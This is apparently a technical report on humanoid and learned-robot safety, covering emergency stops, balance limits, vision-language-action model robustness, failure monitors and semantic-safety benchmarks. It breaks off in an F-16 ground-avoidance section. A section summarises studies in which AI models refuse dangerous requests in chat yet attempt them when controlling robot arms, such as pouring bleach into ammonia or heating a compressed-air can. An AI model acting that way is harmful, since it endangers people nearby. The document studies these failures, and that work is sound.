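Whether a robot can stop where it is depends on its capture point. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022) defines this as a point on the ground where the robot has to keep its centre of pressure to come to a stop. If the robot's footprint covers the capture point, it can stop without another step; otherwise it has to step.

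The simplest model treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height $h$ above the floor, moving at speed $v$. The capture point then lies a distance

$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a small humanoid whose mass is 0.7 metres up and whose toes reach 10 centimetres in front of it. At 0.5 metres per second, a slow walk, the capture point is 13 centimetres ahead, beyond the toes. The robot can stop without a step only below about 0.37 metres per second.

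How quickly the robot can stop also depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the floor, it has a wide base of support and can slow down quickly. In mid-step it has only one foot down, and it usually has to place the other in the right spot before it can stand still. A stop command therefore takes longer to carry out if it arrives mid-step, and a person can trigger one at any point in the stride by breaking a light beam.

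Braking harder does not solve this, because the braking force acts on the feet while most of the mass is higher up, so the robot tips forwards like a standing passenger in a braking bus. In the simple model, the strongest braking that keeps the foot flat on the floor is $9.8 \times 0.1/0.7 = 1.4$ metres per second squared, a small fraction of what a car manages in an emergency. Beyond that limit, the protective stop itself causes the fall. A faster stop is nearly always safer for an ordinary machine, but a humanoid can safely stop only as fast as its balance allows.

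### A humanoid behind a light curtain

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published a study of how much of a humanoid's emergency stop they could build from certified parts. Their robot, a small humanoid called the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the curtain's beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand. The robot could move again only after an operator had cleared the area and confirmed a reset.

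The light curtain and the safety controller are standard products, and engineers know how to calculate their failure rates. The difficulty starts at the robot. An ordinary onboard computer with no safety rating receives the command and passes it to Unitree's walking software, which brings the robot to a halt. The study compares this chain with the Siemens factory stop whose failure rate served as an example at the start of this report:

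| Link | Factory emergency stop | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stop button | 0.9 | Light curtain and stop button; engineers can calculate a rate |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 | Safety controller; engineers can calculate a rate |
| Response | Two contactors (heavy switches) that cut the power | 1.45 | Wireless command, onboard computer and balancing software; rate unknown |
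| Total | | 7.35 | Unknown |

The sum can't be calculated with one term missing, however reliable the other links are. Suppose the makers wanted only performance level d, one grade below the strictest, which allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. If the cell's sensing and decision links were as good as those of the factory stop, they would use less than 1% of that allowance. That would leave nearly all of it for the robot, but somebody would still have to show that the robot stayed within its share. By the rule of three used for road deaths, that would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robots of Agility Robotics, an American company with humanoids in nine customers' facilities, had logged just over 65,000 hours.

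Engineers normally avoid such long tests by using failure data for the parts. That works for contactors, which switch in the same simple way every time. But nobody has comparable data for balancing software, whose success depends on the floor and on the robot's posture, speed and load.

### Twelve lost connections

The Siemens team tested what happens when the wireless link fails. The robot expects regular messages from the safety controller and stops if they cease, much as an air brake comes on when the pressure drops. The team broke the connection in four ways, three times each: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, disconnected a wired link and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

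Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's humanoid, Digit, that had its safety controller outside the robot. When communication failed, the robot fell over, so the added safety equipment had created a new danger. Agility later put a safety controller on board.

Twelve successes in a row are encouraging but weak evidence, because they show with 95% confidence only that the robot falls in fewer than about 22% of such stops. The robot's power, sensors and balancing software were also intact in all 12 trials. Ding and colleagues say that software faults, sensor dropouts and overloaded motors could make the balancing fail during or after a stop. The robot therefore needs almost all of its systems to keep working, unlike the air brake, which needs nothing from the locomotive once the pressure has gone.

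The team planned 20 to 30 trials each of people entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, and of emergency stops during walking and handling. They measured an overall stopping time of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds on video but reported no separate results for those cases. They left other questions to a later study, including how often the system stops for no reason, how many lost data packets it tolerates, and how the stopping distance grows with speed.

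It is unclear which category the G1's emergency stop belongs to. Ding and colleagues tentatively liken it to category 1, which ends with the power off. But the G1 keeps its power on so that it can stay standing, which looks more like category 2, a type not allowed for emergency stops.

### How far away people have to stay

A light curtain protects people only if the robot has stopped by the time they reach it. The standard formula for the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger is

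$$S = K \times T + C,$$

where $K$ is a person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second, and $T$ is the time from the broken beam to the standstill. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that gets through before the curtain registers it. For a curtain that can detect objects 30 millimetres wide, $C$ is about 13 centimetres.

The study's timing figures show where the distance comes from:

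| Step | Longest time (milliseconds) | Distance a person walks (centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 | 2 |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 10 | 2 |
| Safety controller evaluates it | 40 | 6 |
| Wireless command arrives, or the robot registers a lost connection | 192 | 31 |
| Robot's computer processes the command | 20 | 3 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 | 160 |
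| Total | 1,273 | 204 |

Ding and colleagues give a total of about 1.1 seconds, which fits the table if the wireless command takes its usual 30 to 39 milliseconds. The distance is then about 1.8 metres plus $C$. The table covers the case where the link fails just as someone steps through the curtain. The robot may then carry on for up to 192 milliseconds before it detects the loss, which raises the distance to about 2.0 metres plus $C$. Even this larger figure has no margin, because the slowest of the 12 trials took 1.3 seconds.

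Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side of 1.5 metres. If the curtain ran along a long edge of the cell, no spot inside would be far enough from it. If it ran along a short edge, the robot would have to stay within about a metre of the far end. Mounting the curtain further out solves this, and the study treats $S$ as a guide to how far, but the extra floor space then has to stay empty while the robot works.

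The formula also leaves out the robot's own movement. A robot walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second could cover up to another 0.6 metres before it stopped. If the stop ends in a fall, a robot 1.3 metres tall can hit someone more than a metre from its feet. Faster electronics would hardly help, because the time the legs take to stop accounts for 160 of the 204 centimetres.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

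Sun, Pan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens trained a neural network to predict when it would be bad to stop the same model of robot during a similar task. They described the work in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (March 2026).

They start from a fixed stopping routine that brings the robot to a stable stance, with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. For any state $x$ of the robot (its posture, position and motion at one instant), they define

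$$V(x) = P(\text{the robot reaches the stance in time, with no fall or collision} \mid \text{the stop begins in } x).$$

A state counts as safely stoppable if $V(x)$ is above a chosen threshold. Whether a state qualifies depends on the routine, so a better routine makes more states safely stoppable.

Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and finding it by experiment would mean letting a real robot fall thousands of times. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the stops in simulation. They took states from recordings of the task, started the stopping routine in each and noted whether it ended safely. Most states were easy, so they found the kinds of state where the network made its largest errors and sampled those more densely. With about 7,300 examples, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states in simulation. With evenly spaced samples from the same runs, it needed about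 12,600 examples to reach 89.2%.

The researchers tested the network on states from five runs of the real robot that it had not seen in training. It correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. The robot did not carry out the stops. The researchers instead simulated a stop from each state to find out how it would have ended, so the test does not check whether simulated stops match real ones.

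Most of the unsafe states also involved collisions rather than loss of balance. Typically, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something as its arms moved to their final position. The stopping routine takes no account of surrounding objects, and the danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down its load. A routine that kept the arms clear of the conveyor might remove many of the unsafe states. Because collisions were so common, however, high accuracy on this task is only limited evidence about falls.

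Falls became more important when the simulated floor had higher friction. The network then recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%, so it missed more than twice as many. The robot's feet can slip slightly on the usual floor as it brakes, but on a grippier floor they hold, and the forward motion tips the robot over the edge of its feet. The network had learned little about such falls because training had included less variation in friction. A new rubber mat in a factory could have the same effect.

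### Whether 99% accuracy is enough

The researchers can make the network more cautious by changing the threshold. These are their results in simulation, converted to errors per thousand states:

| Unsafe states missed, per 1,000 | Safe states wrongly flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 380 |
| 16 | 214 |
| 35 | 117 |
| 60 | 64 |
| 109 | 32 |
| 185 | 11 |

Sun and colleagues propose that the robot stop automatically whenever the network predicts that the robot is about to lose the ability to stop safely. At the most cautious setting, the robot would stop in more than a third of safe states. Based on the real-robot figures, the network would raise an alarm in roughly half of all states if about 35% were unsafe, as in the training data, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish picking anything up.

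The paper argues that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies safety integrity level 2. Safety integrity levels are grades from 1 to 4, similar to performance levels. The 99% corresponds to the level 2 requirement for a protective function that has to act no more than once a year, which is to fail on fewer than one occasion in 100. A function that has to act more often must instead have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours to meet level 2.

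An emergency stop beside a busy walkway belongs in the second group. Suppose someone triggers it once per eight-hour shift, at a random moment, and 30% of the robot's states are unsafe to stop from. Assume too that every correct warning comes early enough to prevent harm. At the most cautious setting the network misses 0.62% of unsafe states, so stops go wrong without warning at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{8} \times 0.30 \times 0.0062 \approx 0.00023 \text{ per hour},$$

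or about once in 4,300 hours. That is more than 200 times the limit. Most of these failures would be an arm knocking against a conveyor, so the rate of injuries would be much lower. But the accuracy figure would be the same if people triggered the stop once a minute or once a decade, which is why it cannot stand in for a failure rate.

Accuracy on separate states also doesn't measure how often the network would miss a whole dangerous episode. The network judges the robot many times during a single reach for an object. With the same percentages, its misses could be scattered, which does little harm because a warning follows a fraction of a second later, or they could cluster, so that the network may miss about one whole reach in 160. The percentages apply to a simulated floor with a known range of friction, and the friction test shows that this condition matters.

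Ding and colleagues took a more cautious view in August. They wrote that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the failure figures that certification requires. Three of the four also co-wrote the March paper. Their later position is the better one, and the monitor is still useful under it because it shows engineers where the stopping routine fails so that they can improve it.

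### Kneeling before people get close

A robot that has no passive safe state while standing can move towards one before anybody is in danger. Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, does this by monitoring its surroundings for people and responding by moving out of the way, standing still or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

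Kneeling lowers the robot's center of mass and usually spreads its weight over a larger area. If the power then fails, the robot has less far to fall, and halving the height of its center of mass halves the energy of the fall. In some postures it may not fall at all. Agility's robots already used a category 1 stop, and heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Cutting the power afterwards is harmless only if the robot can hold its posture without motors, so sitting or kneeling is a natural way to complete such a stop.

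This is attractive because the robot kneels while everything still works, and no longer needs to balance when the person arrives. But it has to detect the person early enough to finish kneeling. If kneeling took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before it finished. At a blind corner, the robot could still be on its way down when they met. It may also be carrying a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms), which shifts its balance as it bends.

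Detection is also harder to certify for Digit than for the Siemens cell. A light curtain registers anything that breaks a beam, whereas Digit 5 uses cameras, other sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise people. Agility is helping to write a technical specification on using AI in safety functions. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, an earlier Digit's safety controller could provide functions at performance level d. That rating does not cover how likely the robot is to stay upright or to recognise a person behind a stack of boxes.

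Kneeling also reduces the robot's working time. If someone came near every two minutes and each interruption lasted 20 seconds, the robot would lose a sixth of its day. That may be acceptable in a warehouse aisle with little traffic, but in a crowded aisle the robot would spend much of its time on the floor, where people could trip over it.

### Fences, wheels and padding

All of Agility's earlier robots in commercial use worked behind physical barriers. A fence keeps people clear of a falling robot, so cutting the power becomes a reasonable response again and nobody has to certify the balancing software. But enclosures take up space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that a warehouse could not surround each of 150 robots with its own "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". An enclosed robot also can't take over tasks that people do in the open.

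A stable wheeled base restores the passive safe state. A humanoid upper body on a broad four-wheeled base stays upright when it loses power, as long as it isn't reaching too far or braking too hard, and engineers can use ordinary brakes and contactors to stop it. A robot that balances on two wheels still falls over without power, as a walking robot does. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar wheeled machines and a bigger risk near people. Wheels handle stairs poorly, but many factories and warehouses have flat floors.

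Other researchers accept that robots will fall and try to soften the landing. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a controller to protect the robot as it falls, for example by pulling in the legs so that the lower body lands first. Over more than 5,000 falling scenarios, it cut the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. The controller needs working motors, so it would not help after a loss of power, but padding would. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) made a humanoid fall by tripping it, making it slip and cutting its power, and found that a soft covering reduced the median impact pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. Both studies measured the impact on the robot. A softer robot would probably hurt a person less, but it is just as heavy, and neither study shows how badly it would injure someone it fell on.

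### The standard still in draft

None of the existing safety standards quite fits walking robots. According to a 2025 notice from MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply in factories. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, likewise found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology.

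ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard thus defines this class by its lack of a passive safe state. The class includes four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. A separate draft covers industrial mobile robots that stay upright without active control.

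In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, and ISO's technical committee had begun its consultation. If the committee agrees, the text becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote and then goes to a final vote (ISO, 2025). Novanta, which takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around the middle of 2028. Agility notes that a new European law on machinery takes effect in early 2027, so manufacturers will probably have to comply with it for a year or more without a dedicated standard.

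A standard can specify which tests a maker has to pass and what evidence it has to keep, which would be better than every company deciding for itself, but it can't supply the missing failure rate for balancing software. ISO 25785-1 also applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a second part, on installing the robots in a particular workplace, is still to come. The draft explicitly excludes household robots, which would have to kneel, stop or fall among children and pets, although Diez says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry".

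## Robots run by learned models in conditions they were not trained on

A household robot also has to choose its movements in rooms its makers have never seen, and nobody can write rules for every kitchen. Many developers therefore use learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training data. One widely used kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), is a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into motor commands. The best VLAs complete more than 95% of simulated tasks in the conditions they were trained in, but can fail most of the time if someone moves a camera.

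### From camera images to motor commands

A VLA usually starts as a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. Software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. The network uses these numbers to calculate the robot's next movements. In the VLAs that *FailureSpot* (2026) examines, each action sets the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper. OpenVLA, an open model, calculates one action at a time. π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence, calculates 50 actions at a time. The robot carries out the first five and takes new images, and π0 then calculates a new set of 50.

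Developers train these models by imitation. People steer a robot through a task while a computer records the images and their actions. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,\,l,\,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l),$$

where $o$ is the recorded image, $l$ the instruction, $a$ the action the person took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)$ the probability that the network gives to that action. Some models, including π0, measure the error differently, but they also compare the network's output with recorded actions.

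Every term in the training objective comes from a recorded situation, so nothing in it favours stopping over carrying on in a scene unlike any of those recorded. The network still produces an action, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and none of the options is "unfamiliar scene". The robot will stand still only if that happens to resemble what people did in the recordings. Developers can add recordings in which the robot stops, but these will cover only the scenes someone thought to include.

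In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a simulated robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but removed the bottle. The robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. With the bottle back in place, they replaced the instruction with random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before and picked up the dressing.

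### Changing one condition at a time

LIBERO, the standard test for vision-language-action models (VLAs), consists of simulated tabletop tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered seven conditions one at a time and tested ten models. The altered test has 10,030 scenes, according to *DIVA* (2026), which also uses it. Each model trains only on the standard scenes and attempts each altered scene once.

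The first three models in the table are from Fei and colleagues' study. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a model of the same name that predicts future camera images as well as actions.

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 98.2 |
| Camera moved | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
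| Arm starts in a different pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 | 60.8 | 96.2 |
| Instruction reworded | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Lighting changed | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 94.9 | – |
| All seven kinds of change | 16.0 | 53.7 | 71.4 | 80.0 | 87.8 |

The overall figures for OpenVLA and π0 are averages weighted by the number of scenes of each kind.

Moving the camera causes so many failures probably because the models learn to link a place in the image with a movement of the arm. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, since it moves with the hand. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of the scenes with a moved camera. The wrist camera also explains much of the models' tolerance to changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outer camera, three models that had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

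The models coped with reworded instructions largely because they ignored the words, which makes the small effect of rewording less reassuring. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks and almost never when objects were in new places, except that π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. Fei and colleagues report much higher success rates for changed layouts, including 70.4% for π0, partly because many of those scenes only add extra objects to the table, which hardly affects π0's performance.

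Tests on real robots are smaller. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT, a small learned controller that takes no instructions, folded a towel in nine of 15 attempts with the lights in the test enclosure on, but in only one of 15 with them off. *MambaAct* (2026) tested π0.5 at pouring nuts and placing tubes. The model succeeded every time in familiar conditions, but only 86.5% and 76.9% of the time in unfamiliar ones, where the paper's own model succeeded 95.2% and 82.7% of the time.

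The newest models have narrowed the gap. On Fei and colleagues' test, the best overall failure rate fell from 28.6% in 2025 to 12.2% in October 2026. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 84.6% for π0.5, about 31 points above π0. Progress has been slower when the camera is moved. The best model of 2025 succeeded in 66.4% of those scenes, and the best in the ΔWAM comparison succeeded in 75.8%. More varied training may help here too. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), training a real robot on matched images from three cameras improved its success from new camera positions, with the largest gain from the most unusual one.

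These tests count failures to finish a task, such as picking up a bottle, and such failures usually hurt nobody. The tests also cover only seven kinds of change, all of which developers now know about. A model can improve on all seven and still fail under a change the tests leave out, such as a mirror behind the table.

### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

Since a VLA always produces an action, developers add separate software to detect situations it can't handle. One method is to train several models on the same data and compare their outputs. They tend to agree in familiar scenes, where the data constrained them, and to differ elsewhere. Running several large models takes a lot of computation, so some detectors compare one model's successive plans instead. π0 plans 50 actions and carries out five, which leaves 45 that its next plan should roughly repeat. Both methods miss mistakes that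 the outputs agree on, such as reaching for a bottle that is not there.

Other detectors measure how far the network's internal numbers for a new scene are from those it produced in training. They can detect an unfamiliar scene before anything goes wrong, but they may also flag a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth. A learned failure detector is a small network that trains on successful and failed runs and gives each moment a failure score. Developers can also combine methods. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, which catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

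All of these need a threshold, and most recent detectors set it by conformal prediction. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs and note the highest failure score in each. They set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same kind of situation, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only from one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. In general, for $n$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in place

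$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

This guarantee holds for any kind of score, however badly it measures danger. *SAFE* (2025) explains that the guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off in a successful run. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, so a detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit and miss about 95% of failures.

It also depends on every place in the ranking being equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. In an invented example, the highest scores of successful runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. If failed runs have a mean of 3 and the same spread, the detector misses about 9% of them. If the robot is then moved to a dimmer kitchen, where the scores of successful runs rise by 1, false alarms increase to 26%, which is annoying but easy to notice.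 The kitchen might also cause a new type of failure that resembles nothing in the detector's training data. If those failures have a mean score of only 1, the detector misses 74% of them. This is worse than the extra false alarms because nobody notices the missed failures until something breaks.

Evidence is mixed on how well failure detectors work on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that a detector's scores for successful runs stayed similar on tasks it had not seen, so its false-alarm rate may also stay similar. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a harder problem, identifying the type of failure. On a real robot, versions of its detector identified the correct type 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks and 13% to 22% of the time on new ones, where guessing would give 20%.

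Even on a task it had trained for, the safe-stopping monitor in the previous section missed about 6% of a real robot's unsafe states and wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. The robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm, and freezing can be dangerous, for example when it is holding a pan of hot oil over a child.

### Dangers that depend on meaning

A robot can stay within limits on speed, force and distance and still hand a kitchen knife to a toddler or water a plant above an electric socket. The limits do not prevent these actions because the danger depends on what the objects are and who is there. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that collision-avoidance software may let an arm put a phone in water.

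*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that roboticists in 2009 dismissed building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into robots because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle, since developers can write rules in plain English in the model's instructions. The paper introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which compares models' judgements of safety with people's. Automatically amending one set of rules raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

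*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It contains 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos generated from American hospital reports, and 164 images with rules about the robot's own limits, such as a maximum weight. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text. When asked to point to objects that the robot could safely handle, models broke the rules in between 38.6% and 75% of their answers.

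Newer versions test other skills. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5%, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

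### Knowing the danger and acting anyway

A robot can also receive a dangerous instruction from someone who means no harm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading general-purpose models on five such tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of the requests in a written exchange, but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated arm. On a real robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials when they set the hand's position, and three refused 41% of 252 trials when they set the joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the real robot.

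Some of these failures came from perception, as when two models described a baby doll as a bag. But in most trials where Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia, it still tried to pour them together. In the 174 runs where a model went along with heating the can, its notes never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, suggests a reason why a model may attempt harmful tasks when it controls a robot. The control software repeatedly prompted GPT-6 Astra for the next movement towards the user's goal, but never prompted it to judge whether the goal was acceptable. With instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket", the model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover then showed the same model the opening images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction,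 it declined all 15 dangerous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones.

This question therefore missed none of the 15 dangerous cases and raised no false alarms in the 15 safe ones, although with so few cases the true rate of either error could be as high as 20%. The instructions also named both the dangerous object and the place where it could hurt someone. Sun, Leet and colleagues used harder tasks. When they listed the objects and asked for a plan in writing, the models refused the tasks with the burner, a toaster and a lithium battery in 172 of 210 attempts. A similar check before each task might therefore miss nearly one in five of these dangers, even with every object correctly identified.

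Zhu and colleagues' system checks more often, using a separate, faster model to review the task, then each action, and then any pouring or opening of the gripper. It also gives the planning model written safety rules. They tested it on 92 simulated tasks, three times each, and on 13 tasks with a real robot arm. They counted near-harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

| Harmful runs (%) | Simulation, without checks | Simulation, with checks | Real arm, without checks | Real arm, with checks |
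|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0 | 15.4 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.4 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.9 | 38.5 |

The checks added less than 2% to the running time in simulation and slightly raised the number of tasks that the robots completed safely. The four models that caused no harm on the real arm had only 13 runs each, so their true harm rates could still be as high as about 20%. They also failed to complete either of two tasks near people, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife. A robot that does little can easily avoid harm. For example, Dream-1, a commercial robot model, harmed nobody in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28% of them.

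Gemini 4 Argon's 9.1% is compatible with its 99.5% on ASIMOV-Jailbreak because most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks involve no trickery, and a robot that can resist an attacker may still carry a drink over a laptop.

### Broad training and written rules

Many researchers expect learned models to handle unforeseen situations better than written rules do. A rule covers the situations its writers anticipated, while a model trained on billions of images and sentences can draw on something relevant in almost any situation. Grover's test supports this, since nobody had written a rule about knives in toy baskets. So do the hospital reports, which describe unusual accidents that people have had. For movement, Fei and colleagues found that models with more varied training were generally more robust.

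Zhu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA report in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded much more often than π0.5 on the RoboLab-120 set of robot tasks. Other researchers they cite found that it can control robot arms without any training to do so. But each of its decisions took about 285 times as long as one of π0.5's, which is too slow to react when a child reaches into the robot's path.

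None of these experiments includes a robot that follows only written rules, so the comparison is indirect. It is still convincing for tasks in homes, where a list of rules would leave out most of what matters. In a fenced factory cell, a light curtain remains the better choice.

The argument concerns average behaviour, however, and a guarantee is a different kind of claim. Let $p(s)$ be how often situation $s$ occurs and $h(s)$ the chance of harm in it. Better average behaviour means a lower value of

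$$\sum_s p(s)\,h(s),$$

while a guarantee requires $h(s)$ to stay below some limit in every situation within the operating domain. A model can improve the average and get worse in particular situations. ΔWAM had the best overall score in its comparison, but its success with moved cameras was 14.9 points below that of the best competitor.

The test results also fall far short of the reliability that engineers expect of a protective function. GPT-6 Astra had no harmful runs in 276 simulations, which shows, at best, that the true rate is below about 1.1%. If a household robot met one such danger a day, a rate of 1.1% would mean a failure about every 2,200 hours, while performance level d allows one in a million hours. The true rate may be much lower, but 276 runs are too few to establish that.

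Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar function as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, as it could in much housework.

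DeepMind puts several layers of protection around the model, including conventional ones such as collision avoidance. This makes sense because a safety filter can override dangerous commands regardless of why the model gave them. But engineers must be able to define the danger in measurable terms, such as the distance between an arm and a person's head. To stop a robot from handing a knife to a toddler, the filter would have to identify the knife and the toddler, which would require another learned model.

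## Automatic ground avoidance in fighter jets: an override that works

A computer can use an aircraft's position, its motion and a map to tell when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, without recognising any objects. Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a safety filter that does this, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When it predicts a crash, it takes control from the pilot for a few seconds and pulls the aircraft up.

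*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

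### Why warnings were not enough

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. The Air Force first tried warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 146 metres of height every second, so if the pilot takes two seconds to react, the warning has to sound nearly 300 metres above the point where an automatic recovery could start. Fighter pilots often fly through that range of heights on purpose, so they heard many needless warnings and learned to ignore them.

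Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. More training did not prevent these crashes, and experienced pilots crashed this way as often as less experienced ones.

### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS combines satellite navigation with a stored map of terrain heights. Its software repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It selects the part of the map that the aircraft could soon reach. This is a fan ahead of an aircraft flying straight, a fan bent into the turn for one that is turning, and an octagon for one in a steep dive.
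2. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground ahead.
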